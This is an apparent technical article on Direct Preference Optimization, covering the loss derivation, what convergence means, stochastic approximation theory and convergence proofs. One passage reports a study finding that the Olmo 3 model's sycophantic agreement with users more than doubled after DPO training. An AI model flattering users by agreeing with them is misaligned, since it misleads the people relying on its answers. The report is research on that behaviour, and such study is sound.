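# Convergence and Failure in Direct Preference Optimization

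## Direct preference optimization and the meanings of convergence

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two responses to it. A human rater, or a second model acting as judge, prefers one of them (the chosen response) to the other (the rejected response). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with high scores. DPO replaces both steps with a single loss similar to that of an ordinary classifier.

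Classic RLHF keeps four models in memory at once and DPO only two, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024). One is the policy, the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The other is a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the starting checkpoint, whose probabilities DPO compares with the policy's. In the original DPO experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries of forum posts better than the reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF.

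In 2026 DPO is one of several training stages. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example responses, and precedes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is right. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide from November, presents roughly this order as the standard pipeline. The developers of the open Olmo models explain in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that they keep DPO because it is cheap, stable and easy to iterate on, "despite its critics". *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) places it between SFT and reinforcement learning, with 150,000 pairs.

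Other developers vary the order. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes an online form of DPO, in which the current policy writes two new responses to each prompt and a reward model ranks them. For the reasoning models, this stage comes last, after reinforcement learning. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes going straight from SFT to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, since a program can check the answer to every prompt in its training data. All of this concerns open models, and the makers of the strongest proprietary systems do not publish their recipes.

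### Preferences, rewards and the penalty

DPO starts from the same two assumptions as RLHF. The first is the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the probability of a rater preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, so equal rewards give a preference probability of 50%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%. The model is restrictive because reward differences add up along a chain. If raters prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, the model requires them to prefer A to C about 98.8% of the time. If they prefer A to C only 90% of the time, no assignment of rewards fits all three rates, even though their ranking is consistent. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this misfit in *Statistical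 Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* by adding up the log-odds around triangles of responses, and show that a larger network does not remove it.

The second assumption concerns what the policy should do with the rewards. For each prompt, it should maximize

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the reference model, and E is the average over responses drawn from π. The KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another; here it is the average of log(π/π₀) under π. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, and a large β keeps the policy close to the reference. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty serves to keep the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate and to preserve variety.

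### From the objective to the loss

The derivation begins by solving this maximization exactly. Writing the KL term as an average and collecting everything under one logarithm gives

J(π) = −β E[ log( π(y|x) / (π₀(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β)) ) ].

The denominator is the reference distribution with each response reweighted by its reward. It does not sum to one, so it is not yet a distribution. Dividing it by its own sum over all responses, Z(x) = Σ π₀(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β), turns it into one:

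π⋆(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The objective then becomes J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π⋆). Only the second term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So π⋆ is the unique optimum, and the objective for any other policy π is lower by exactly β KL(π ‖ π⋆).

This closed form is of little direct use, since nobody can compute a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead:

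r(x, y) = β log( π⋆(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Replacing π⋆ with the current policy in the first term on the right gives the implicit reward. The normalizer Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so the β log Z(x) terms cancel.

What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of a policy and the reference. DPO puts the trainable policy there and fits it by maximum likelihood. Let y⁺ be the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one, and define the margin

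m = log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ),

with the scaled margin z = βm. The DPO loss for a pair is

L = −log σ(z),

averaged over the dataset. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so m = 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69.

The derivation identifies the optimal policy but does not establish whether gradient descent reaches it. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and RLHF share an optimal policy even when preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, provided that RLHF uses the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward and that such a reward exists.

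### What an update does

The derivative of −log σ(z) with respect to z is −σ(−z), and the reference is frozen, so its terms drop out. The gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is therefore

∇L = −β σ(−z) [ ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ].

A step against this gradient pushes towards a higher log-probability for the chosen response and a lower one for the rejected response. The weight σ(−z) is the probability of the wrong ordering under the implicit rewards. It is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.9 at z = −2.2, where the policy orders the pair wrongly, 0.1 at z = 2.2, and below 0.01 at z = 5. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues trained without the weight, the language model degenerated.

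The reference enters the gradient only through this weight. No separate term pulls the policy back toward the reference, and a given label always pushes the margin in the same direction, however large the margin has become. Only a contrary label on the same pair or the influence of other pairs can reverse that push.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed a variant, identity preference optimization (IPO), that behaves differently here. Their objection to DPO is that it works with the log-odds of a preference, which grow without limit as the preference approaches certainty and eventually overwhelm any fixed penalty. IPO takes as its reward the probability that a response beats a randomly drawn alternative, a number that cannot exceed 1. The closed-form optimum has the same shape as before, so the ideal margin for two responses is the difference between their winning probabilities, divided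 by β. To estimate this from individual labels, the method counts each pair twice, with a target of 1/β in the order that the rater preferred and 0 in the reverse order. Up to a constant, the two squared errors combine into

L(IPO) = (m − 1/(2β))².

The gradient of this loss changes sign at m = 1/(2β), so a pair whose margin has overshot the target gets pulled back.

### A worked example

Suppose that many raters compare responses A and B to one prompt, and 90% of them prefer A. With the margin measured in A's favour, the average DPO loss is

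−0.9 log σ(z) − 0.1 log σ(−z).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.9 σ(−z) = 0.1 σ(z), so e^z = 9 and z = log 9 ≈ 2.2. In general, as Wills and colleagues state, the minimizer of the logistic loss is the log-odds of the preference. At z = log 9 the loss is about 0.33, the lowest any policy can reach.

With β = 0.1, a scaled margin of 2.2 means m ≈ 22. The odds of A over B are then 9¹⁰ (about 3.5 billion) times the odds under the reference. With β = 1, the factor would be 9. A weak penalty therefore turns a nine-in-ten preference into near certainty, which is the correct solution of the penalized objective and not a training failure.

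The optimal margins for IPO are much smaller, and they level off as the raters approach unanimity:

| Share of raters preferring A | DPO: optimal z | DPO: optimal m (β = 0.1) | IPO: optimal m (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 22 | 4 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no finite value | no finite value | 5 |

Real datasets often record only one preference judgment per pair, which puts them in the bottom row, where DPO's margin has no finite optimum. Ministral 3 avoids this by weighting the two possible orderings by the reward model's estimated probability of each. This is the same kind of loss as the 90/10 loss above.

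Values of β from different reports are hard to compare. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists β = 25 for one DPO stage and β = 0.1 for an online DPO stage. The value of 25 applies to a length-normalized loss, which divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. For a 250-token response, it is equivalent to β = 0.1 in the standard loss.

### Four things that "converges" can mean

Writers on DPO use "converges" for at least four different outcomes: the loss stops falling, the parameters settle, the policy reaches the optimum π⋆ of the KL-penalized objective, or the responses become good and stay good. Rafailov and colleagues use the word in the last sense when they report that DPO "converges to its best performance relatively quickly", since they plot win rate. The training loss is the easiest of the four to monitor, but a loss that has stopped falling doesn't guarantee any of the other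 three outcomes.

A flat loss curve does not guarantee that the parameters have settled. When all the raters prefer A, the DPO loss is 0.007 at a margin of z = 5 and 0.00005 at z = 10, so the curve looks flat on a plot even though the margin has doubled. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained a toy policy on a consistent ranking of three responses, with one adjustable score for each. DPO drove the probability of the top response towards 1 at every penalty strength they tried. They describe this as convergence to a deterministic policy. The probabilities do approach a limit, but the scores behind them do not, because a probability of exactly 1 requires an infinite gap between scores.

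A minimal loss also does not identify the KL-penalized optimum, because the loss depends on the policy only through the margin, and many policies share a margin. Take β = 1 and the 90% example, and let the reference give probability 0.20 to A, 0.20 to B and 0.60 to all other responses together. A policy with probabilities 0.36, 0.04 and 0.60 and a policy with 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90 both have m = log 9, the optimal value. Both therefore reach the lowest loss possible on these data, but at most one of them can be π⋆. Which one, if either, depends on the rewards of the other responses, and the data contain no comparisons involving those responses.

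Under the second policy, the chosen response has lost more than half of its probability even though the loss reached its minimum. This effect is called likelihood displacement. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert points to a DPO run on a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the margin widened while the log-probability of the chosen responses drifted down.

A low loss is an even weaker guarantee of good responses. Wills and colleagues show that it ensures the policy has raised the odds of the preferred response, relative to the reference, in a high share of pairs. Their bound allows this share to fall short of the best achievable by the square root of twice the excess loss, so an excess of 0.01 still permits a shortfall of 14 percentage points. The guarantee also covers only the change in odds, so the policy may still favour the rejected response. If the reference favours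 the rejected response by 100 to 1, a ninefold increase in the preferred response's odds leaves the rejected one ahead by about 11 to 1.

Experiments support this. Mahadik, Golebiowski and Salinas (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained models of several sizes over a dense grid of settings and found that the settings with the lowest validation loss corresponded only weakly to those with the best benchmark results. On this evidence, the loss is a poor guide even for choosing between runs, which is less demanding than establishing that a run has succeeded.

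Liu and colleagues reported that their first DPO run on Instella-MoE converged, but the resulting model was less accurate on benchmarks than the SFT checkpoint it started from. The same recipe caused no such decline in a conventional, dense model. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many specialized subnetworks. Its load-balancing mechanism, set up for the much higher learning rates of earlier stages, kept adjusting this routing during DPO. By the end, the top-ranked expert differed from that of the SFT model for 54% of tokens. With load balancing switched off, the figure was 5%, and DPO improved the responses while preserving the model's reasoning. Because the problem arose outside the preference loss, the loss curve was a poor way to detect it.

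A policy could also reach π⋆ and still give worse answers, because π⋆ is optimal only for the reward implied by the labels. Many of Olmo 3's preference pairs consist of a response from a 32-billion-parameter model, always labelled as chosen, and one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, always labelled as rejected. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after the DPO stage. Training on the pairs from these two models alone produced more sycophantic agreement than training on pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged.

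A model can give good responses even if nothing in its training has settled. Liu and colleagues stop DPO after three quarters of one pass through their preference pairs, and the developers of Apertus 1.5 train for a single pass in their length-normalized stage. Both teams also lower the learning rate linearly during training, so the parameters change more slowly over time whether or not they are near a minimum.

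## What stochastic approximation requires of a training run

Stochastic approximation, the theory of iterations that follow a noisy estimate of a direction, gives conditions under which the parameters of a training run settle. It covers stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step uses the gradient from a small random batch of examples instead of the whole dataset.

### The original problem

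Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, considered an experimenter who wants to solve M(x) = c for an increasing function M that nobody can compute. The experimenter can only choose a level x and observe a random result Y whose average is M(x). In a bioassay, for instance, x might be a dose, and each trial shows only whether the subject responded. The procedure corrects the level after every trial:

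xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + aₖ (c − Yₖ).

Robbins and Monro proved that the average squared error tends to zero if the results stay within fixed limits, M never decreases and has a positive slope at the solution, and the step sizes aₖ shrink like 1/k.

DPO on a single pair is a problem of this kind. Take the earlier example in which 90% of raters prefer A to B, give the policy one adjustable score per response, and ask a new rater at every step. Let vₖ be 1 if that rater prefers A and 0 otherwise. The DPO update then changes the scaled margin by

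zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + 2β² aₖ (vₖ − σ(zₖ)).

The average of vₖ is 0.9, so the procedure solves σ(z) = 0.9. All the assumptions of the 1951 theorem hold, so z converges to log 9, the minimizer of the loss. If every rater prefers A, the equation becomes σ(z) = 1, which has no solution, so the theorem no longer applies.

### Following the average differential equation

For a model with many parameters θ, the general recursion is

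θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + aₖ (h(θₖ) + ξₖ₊₁).

Here h(θ) is the average update direction at θ, and the noise ξ is the difference between a particular batch's update direction and that average. For SGD on a fixed loss L, h(θ) = −∇L(θ).

The differential-equation method compares this recursion with the noiseless equation dθ/dt = h(θ), taking the time after k steps to be the sum of the first k step sizes. As the steps shrink, more of them fit into each unit of time, so their noise increasingly cancels, while h hardly changes from one step to the next. The iterates therefore follow a solution of the equation more and more closely over any fixed length of time. In the one-pair example, the equation is dz/dt = 2β²(0.9 − σ(z)), and every solution moves towards log 9.

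The argument needs four conditions. Katselis (2026), in *Occupation Measures in the ODE Method*, states the first three in their modern form.

1. The average direction is smooth, meaning that ‖h(θ) − h(θ′)‖ ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖ for some constant L. The differential equation then has exactly one solution from each starting point.
2. The step sizes satisfy Σ aₖ = ∞ and Σ aₖ² < ∞. The first requirement lets the clock run forever, so that the iterates can cover any distance. The second keeps the total variance of the accumulated noise finite.
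3. The noise has mean zero given everything that has happened so far, and its variance grows no faster than the squared size of the parameters: E[ξₖ₊₁ | past] = 0 and E[‖ξₖ₊₁‖² | past] ≤ C(1 + ‖θₖ‖²).
4. The iterates stay bounded. With probability 1, ‖θₖ‖ remains below some finite limit, which may differ from run to run.

The two requirements on step sizes are called the Robbins–Monro conditions. A step size of 1/k meets both, a constant step size fails the second, and a step size of 1/k² fails the first.

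These conditions imply that the iterates approach a connected set that solutions of the differential equation never leave. Such a set can be a closed loop, so the conditions alone do not guarantee convergence to a point. That requires a stable rest point, where h is zero and small disturbances die out. According to a theorem restated in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025), the iterates converge to the rest point with probability 1 if it attracts solutions from every starting point. If it attracts only nearby solutions, and the iterates always have some chance of coming near it, they converge to it with positive probability.

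SGD on a fixed loss cannot settle into a loop, because the loss falls along every solution except where the gradient is zero. This makes the loss a Lyapunov function, and it means SGD can settle only at stationary points. On a non-convex loss, these include local minima and saddle points as well as global minima. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (Jin, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proves under further assumptions that the gradient tends to zero and the loss tends to its value at some stationary point, but the theorem does not determine which one.

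The lecture notes *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) present a stronger condition on the loss, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared gradient to be at least proportional to the gap between the current loss and its minimum. Every stationary point is then a global minimum, even if the loss is not convex, and gradient descent with exact gradients converges linearly. DPO violates this condition on a unanimous pair. For large z, the loss and its gradient both shrink like e^(−z), so the squared gradient shrinks much faster than the loss.

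For a network trained with DPO, stationarity means only that the parameter gradients from all the preference pairs sum to zero. This can happen even when the policy fits few of the pairs well.

### Checking DPO on a fixed dataset

The noise condition is the easiest to meet. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, 2026) points out that drawing pairs at random from a fixed dataset makes the gradient estimate unbiased, whichever model wrote the responses. Poor coverage harms the policy that training is meant to reach, but does not bias the gradient estimate.

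Common practice departs from this requirement in two ways. Training code usually shuffles the dataset and draws examples from it without replacement, so late in an epoch the remaining examples are no longer a fresh random draw. Most developers also clip large gradients or use the Adam optimizer, which rescales each coordinate by a running estimate of its size. The average of a clipped or rescaled gradient is generally not the gradient of the loss. Katselis notes that clipping may limit the size of the noise without keeping it unbiased.

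The DPO loss guarantees only part of the variance requirement. The sigmoid weight in the DPO gradient never exceeds 1, so a single pair's gradient is at most β times as long as the difference between the two responses' score vectors, ∇log π(y⁺|x) and ∇log π(y⁻|x), but the loss doesn't limit that difference. Jiang assumes a bound on the average squared score per token and derives a variance bound proportional to β² and to the length of the response.

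That assumption concerns responses sampled from the current policy, but offline pairs come from other sources. When the policy generates the responses itself, the scores of successive tokens average to zero and largely cancel. The scores in offline responses can all point the same way, so the squared norm of their sum can grow with the square of the response length.

Smoothness has a similar status. The slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, and for a log-linear policy, whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features, Jiang obtains an explicit smoothness constant. In a deep network the layers multiply one another, so gradients can change faster and faster as the weights grow. A single constant L may not bound that rate of change everywhere, though one usually exists within any bounded region. *Nonconvex optimization and convergence of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) makes its assumptions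 on bounded sets, so a proof must separately show that the iterates stay bounded.

Developers choose the step sizes, and recent work has widened their options. In *Almost Sure Convergence of Nonlinear Stochastic Approximation*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replace the classical requirement Σ aₖ² < ∞ with Σ aₖᵖ < ∞, where p is any power above 1 for which the noise has a finite p-th moment. For steps of the form k^(−q), this means 1/p < q ≤ 1. They also construct a counterexample in which convergence fails for q ≤ 1/p, so widening the range would require further assumptions. If the noise is heavy-tailed with infinite variance, the steps must decay faster than the classical requirement demands. Bounded noise has finite moments of every order, so it allows any 0 < q ≤ 1.

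If the score differences in DPO are bounded, its noise is bounded too, and the noise would not rule out very slow step-size decay. But Nguyen and colleagues also assume a steady pull towards a unique rest point, which a network does not generally have. Jin and colleagues relax the step-size conditions for non-convex losses without that assumption, but they require the loss to grow to infinity as the parameters do, which prevents the iterates from escaping.

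DPO does not meet this requirement. On a unanimous pair, the loss falls towards zero as the margin goes to infinity. Even with divided raters, adding the same constant to every response's score changes neither the policy nor the loss. This is harmless in the simple model with one score per response, because the gradient never points in that direction. The unanimous pair is an obstacle, however, because the gradient always pushes the margin higher.

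Ljung's 1977 convergence proof assumed that the iterates stay bounded, as Jin and colleagues recount. Later treatments, including the textbooks by Borkar and by Kushner and Yin, often enforce boundedness, for example by moving any iterate that leaves a chosen region back inside. For a unanimous pair, the iterates would then settle at the edge of the region, at a margin that reflects the developer's choice of region rather than the preferences.

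It is better to prove boundedness where possible. Katselis derives it from a Lyapunov function that grows with the squared distance from the rest point and decreases at a proportional rate. *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2026) first shows that the iterates stay in a bounded region, then that their distance to the set of critical points tends to zero. The proof covers only networks without nonlinear layers, so it does not carry over to a transformer.

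Weight decay is a partial remedy for DPO. The DPO loss is never negative, so adding a positive multiple of ‖θ‖² makes the total loss grow in every direction. The optimum then depends on the size of the weight decay and is no longer that of the original loss. Changing the penalty strength β does not have the same effect, because β only rescales the margin.

### When the policy writes the responses

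In on-policy training, the current policy generates the pairs, so their distribution changes with every update. The noise condition can still hold because, given the current parameters, the update direction from a fresh batch differs from the average direction by an error with mean zero. The harder problem is that the average direction may no longer be the gradient of any loss.

Let J(θ; φ) be the average loss of a policy with parameters θ on pairs generated with parameters φ. Changing θ affects the on-policy loss J(θ; θ) by changing both the loss on given pairs and which pairs appear. Online preference methods usually include only the first effect in the gradient. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) defines online IPO this way, with a "stop-gradient" on the sampling distribution.

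*Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* (Li and Wai, 2024) gives a small example of what can go wrong. Performative prediction is the study of models whose outputs alter the data they later train on. Suppose the loss is half the squared distance between θ and a sample, and the samples have mean Aθ for some matrix A. The average update direction is then −(I − A)θ. The matrix of derivatives of a gradient is always symmetric, so if A is not symmetric, this direction is not the gradient of any function. For some choices of A, solutions of the differential equation dθ/dt = −(I − A)θ circle the origin forever.

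Preferences can also produce a rotation. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* shows that the expected online IPO update is the same as the self-play update in a two-player game with a KL penalty for each player. The update's rest point is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that is a best response to itself.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies three responses in a rock-paper-scissors cycle, where each is preferred to the next with probability 1/2 + b. In each round, the new policy is the exact solution to the IPO problem on pairs from the previous policy. With fully on-policy sampling and a fixed uniform reference, the paper's condition for persistent oscillation around the equilibrium reduces to b/β > √3. If each response is preferred to the next 90% of the time, b is 0.4, and the policy oscillates when β is below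 about 0.23.

Solving the whole problem in each round amounts to taking a very large step, and in this example the oscillation comes from the length of that step. The differential equation describes small steps. Linearizing the online IPO update around the same equilibrium gives a rotation at a speed proportional to b/√3 and a contraction at a speed proportional to β. Solutions of the equation that start nearby therefore spiral inward for every positive β, although the average direction is not a gradient.

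*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* proves that, if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the optimum of the KL-penalized objective remains a stationary point when DPO is run on-policy. The average update on a pair is proportional to P − σ(z), where P is the share of raters who prefer the first response, and at the optimum this difference is zero for every pair. The sampling distribution only changes how much weight each pair gets, so the overall average update is also zero.

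In the model with one score per response, the average update widens a pair's margin when it is too small and narrows it when it is too large. If the step is small, this reduces the total squared distance between the scores and their optimal values. This holds for every pair, so it holds however pairs are sampled. The squared distance is therefore a Lyapunov function even when no fixed loss exists, and it keeps the iterates bounded if the step sizes meet the Robbins–Monro conditions. The argument fails for a network, where an update on one pair also changes the margins of others.

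Sampling only the rejected responses from the policy is an intermediate case. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) shows that the DPO gradient is then close to the gradient of the supervised fine-tuning loss on the fixed chosen responses plus a penalty for departing from the reference model. The average update therefore nearly follows a fixed objective again.

More general guarantees depend on how strongly the data respond to the parameters. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) proves convergence to a stable point, where the model is optimal for the data it generates. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning its curvature stays above some positive level, and that the data respond weakly enough relative to that curvature. The DPO loss is not strongly convex even on a single pair, because its curvature approaches zero as the margin grows.

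According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), training without convexity can be expected only to reach points where the average update is small but not necessarily zero. Li and Wai bound the size of this update, with a remainder term that increases with the noise and with the sensitivity of the data to the parameters. One version of their theorem also requires a bounded loss. The DPO loss grows without limit as z falls, so that version applies only if the margins are bounded.

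### What a run of one to three epochs can guarantee

The Robbins–Monro conditions apply to infinite sequences of step sizes and don't restrict any finite part of one. Developers could extend the step sizes of a completed run to either satisfy or violate the conditions. The usual schedule lowers the learning rate to zero at a planned last step, so the step sizes have a finite sum and the parameters stop wherever they happen to be.

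A training run can meet these conditions and still converge too slowly to be practical. With step sizes a/k, the sum of the step sizes after k steps grows only like a·log(k). If the squared error decays exponentially at rate c in that sum, it is roughly proportional to k^(−ac) after k steps. With ac = 0.1, reducing it tenfold takes ten billion times as many steps.

The number of epochs also affects which loss the theory describes. During a first pass over independently collected pairs, each new example gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the loss over the wider population of prompts and raters. If raters in that population disagree, a pair's optimal margin can be finite. On later passes, the run increasingly fits the recorded labels, and a pair with a single label is treated as if all raters agreed.

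Finite-time bounds avoid the appeal to infinity by limiting the error after a stated number of steps. For ordinary training in one place, Jiang's bound for DPO simplifies to

average of E‖∇L‖² ≤ 2(L₀ − L*)/(aK) + 2aSV.

Here K is the number of steps, a is a sufficiently small constant step size, S is the smoothness constant and V bounds the variance of the gradient. L₀ is the initial loss and L* is the lowest possible loss. Since DPO starts at a loss of log 2, the gap L₀ − L* is at most 0.69. A larger step size reduces the first term and increases the second. With a proportional to 1/√K, the bound shrinks like 1/√K, so extending a run from one epoch to three lowers it by a factor of only about 1.7. Halving the guaranteed size of the gradient takes 16 times as many steps.

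This bound is weaker than it may look because, unlike the asymptotic theorem, it does not require the iterates to stay bounded. On a unanimous pair, the gradient tends to zero while the margin grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, so the run gets ever closer to stationarity but the parameters never converge. Jiang's explicit constants apply only to the log-linear policy, and nobody has comparable values for a large transformer.

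Bounds on the distance to the optimum need more structure. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (Chen and Maguluri, 2026) surveys such bounds for iterations whose noiseless version is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor. With a constant step size, the influence of the starting point decays geometrically, but an error proportional to the step size remains. With a step size of a/k at iteration k, the squared error falls like 1/k if a is above a threshold set by the strength of the contraction, and more slowly if a is below it.

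*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves a result of this type for online DPO in the model with one score per response. With suitable mixtures of sampling distributions and unbiased but noisy gradients, the error shrinks linearly until it reaches the scale of the noise. One of the two methods must discard some pairs whose scaled margin exceeds 1 in absolute value, because large margins would invalidate the bound. Large margins cause the same problem for uniform sampling, and the paper guarantees no rate for it under noisy gradients.

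## The case that preference optimization converges

For deep networks, the general theory guarantees little beyond small gradients. For example, a bound in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) applies only to the smallest gradient in a DPO run. Much stronger theorems, with explicit convergence rates, hold for simpler policies. Most of these theorems rely on the fact that the DPO loss is convex in the margins, which makes training a convex problem when the margins are linear in the parameters.

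### Policies with fixed features

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, study log-linear policies. Each response has a fixed feature vector ψ(x, y) of length at most 1, and training changes only the weights θ:

π(y|x) = e^(θ·ψ(x,y)) / Σ e^(θ·ψ(x,y′)).

The denominator is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels from the margin. This leaves θ·(ψ⁺ − ψ⁻) minus a constant that depends on the reference model, so DPO becomes logistic regression on feature differences.

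The method is projected gradient descent, which moves θ back to the surface of a ball of radius B whenever a step takes it outside. The final margin on a unanimous pair then depends on B.

The proof combines two properties of the loss. One is smoothness, with constant S. The other is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition mentioned earlier. In symbols, there must be some C > 0 such that

½‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ C (L(θ) − L*),

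where L* is the lowest loss in the ball. Without the projection, a step of size 1/S lowers a smooth loss by at least ‖∇L‖²/(2S). By the condition, this is at least a fraction C/S of the remaining excess, so

L(θₜ) − L* ≤ (1 − C/S)ᵗ (L(θ₀) − L*).

This is linear convergence, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. Nika and colleagues use a variant of the condition that accounts for the projection.

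Their smoothness constant is S = β² e^(2β(B+J)), where J is β times the largest log-ratio that the reference assigns within any pair. With B = 10 and J = 0, S is about 0.074 for β = 0.1 and about 485 million for β = 1. A step size of 1/S would be 13.5 for β = 0.1 and two billionths for β = 1.

The formula greatly overstates the curvature. The slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, and two feature vectors of length at most 1 differ by at most 2, so the curvature never exceeds β² × 1/4 × 4 = β². This is 0.01 for β = 0.1 and 1 for β = 1. The exponential does matter for the smallest curvature in the ball. When β = 0.1, scaled margins there can be as large as 2 in absolute value, where the sigmoid's slope is 0.105. When β = 1, they can reach 20, where the slope is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. In the worst case, linear convergence at β = 1 could therefore take hundreds of millions of steps. A run whose scaled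 margins stay between −2 and 2 avoids this problem at either value of β.

The proof of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition also has a gap. It assumes that the squared length of the summed gradient is at least the sum of the squared lengths of the pairs' gradients. This can fail when those gradients point in opposing directions. For example, when two raters disagree about the same pair, their feature differences are opposite and their gradients cancel at the optimum, but the proof's inequality implies that the summed gradient is nonzero there.

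Projected gradient descent still converges linearly if it is confined to the directions spanned by the feature differences in the data, because the loss is strongly convex along those directions within the ball. The constant C then depends on the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the feature differences, which can be tiny if the feature differences barely vary along some directions.

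Nika and colleagues' final bound on the error after t steps on n pairs is of order (1/β)(1 − β/n)ᵗ. This error is the average squared error in the margin m over the recorded pairs, so the theorem does not cover responses outside the dataset. At this rate, with β = 0.1 and the 150,000 pairs used for Instella-MoE, it would take 1.5 million steps to reduce the error by a factor of 2.7. Each step is a full pass through the data, whereas developers usually make one to three passes.

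The same paper adds this optimization error to the statistical error from having limited data. If the optimal policy is log-linear with d features, the shortfall in the KL-penalized objective has order

d/(βn) + (1/β)(1 − β/n)ᵗ.

Training beyond about (n/β) log(n/d) steps, ignoring constants, brings little benefit because the statistical term then dominates. Nika and colleagues note that d usually exceeds n for large language models, which makes the statistical term too large for the guarantee to be useful.

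*Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) uses a similar setting to compare an ordinary starting checkpoint with one produced by meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly to new tasks. If the smallest curvature is μ and the step size is a, each step multiplies the distance to the optimum by at most 1 − aμ. Under this bound, starting half as far from the optimum saves about log(2)/(aμ) steps, whatever the required accuracy.

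### One score per response

Shi, Zhou and Du give explicit constants in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*. Their policy has one adjustable score per response, so it is log-linear with a separate feature for each response. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with rewards between 0 and 1, that the policy starts at the reference policy, and that every step uses the exact gradient, computed from the true preference probabilities.

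The error for a pair is the true reward difference minus the scaled margin z. Its absolute value is at most 1 at the start. If the sampler draws all pairs equally often, the absolute error after T steps is at most 0.588ᵀ for every pair, which is below 0.01 after nine steps. The bound does not depend on β or the number of responses n, because the step size compensates for both.

A short argument gives almost the same constant. Let e(y) be the true reward of response y minus its implicit reward, so that the error for a pair is e(y) − e(y′). The update on a pair is proportional to P − σ(z), where P is the true preference probability. By the mean value theorem, this equals s(y, y′)(e(y) − e(y′)), where s(y, y′) is the slope of the sigmoid somewhere between the true reward difference and z. With a suitable step size, one update is

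e(y) ← e(y) − (4/n) Σ s(y, y′)(e(y) − e(y′)).

No slope exceeds 1/4, so each new e(y) is a weighted average of the old values. The spread between the largest and smallest values therefore never exceeds its initial limit of 1. This keeps z between −2 and 2, where the slope is at least 0.105, so each average gives every old value a weight of at least 0.42/n. Any two averages therefore share at least 42% of their weight, and the new spread is at most 58% of the old one.

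Shi, Zhou and Du also construct an example with three responses in which uniform sampling converges no faster than linearly. For example, with rewards of 0, 0 and 1, the slope near the optimum is 0.25 for the pair with equal rewards and 0.197 for the other two pairs. Errors between the two responses with equal rewards therefore shrink faster than errors between those responses and the third. A single step size can almost eliminate either kind of error in one step, but not both. With the best constant step size, about 8% of a typical small error remains after each step.

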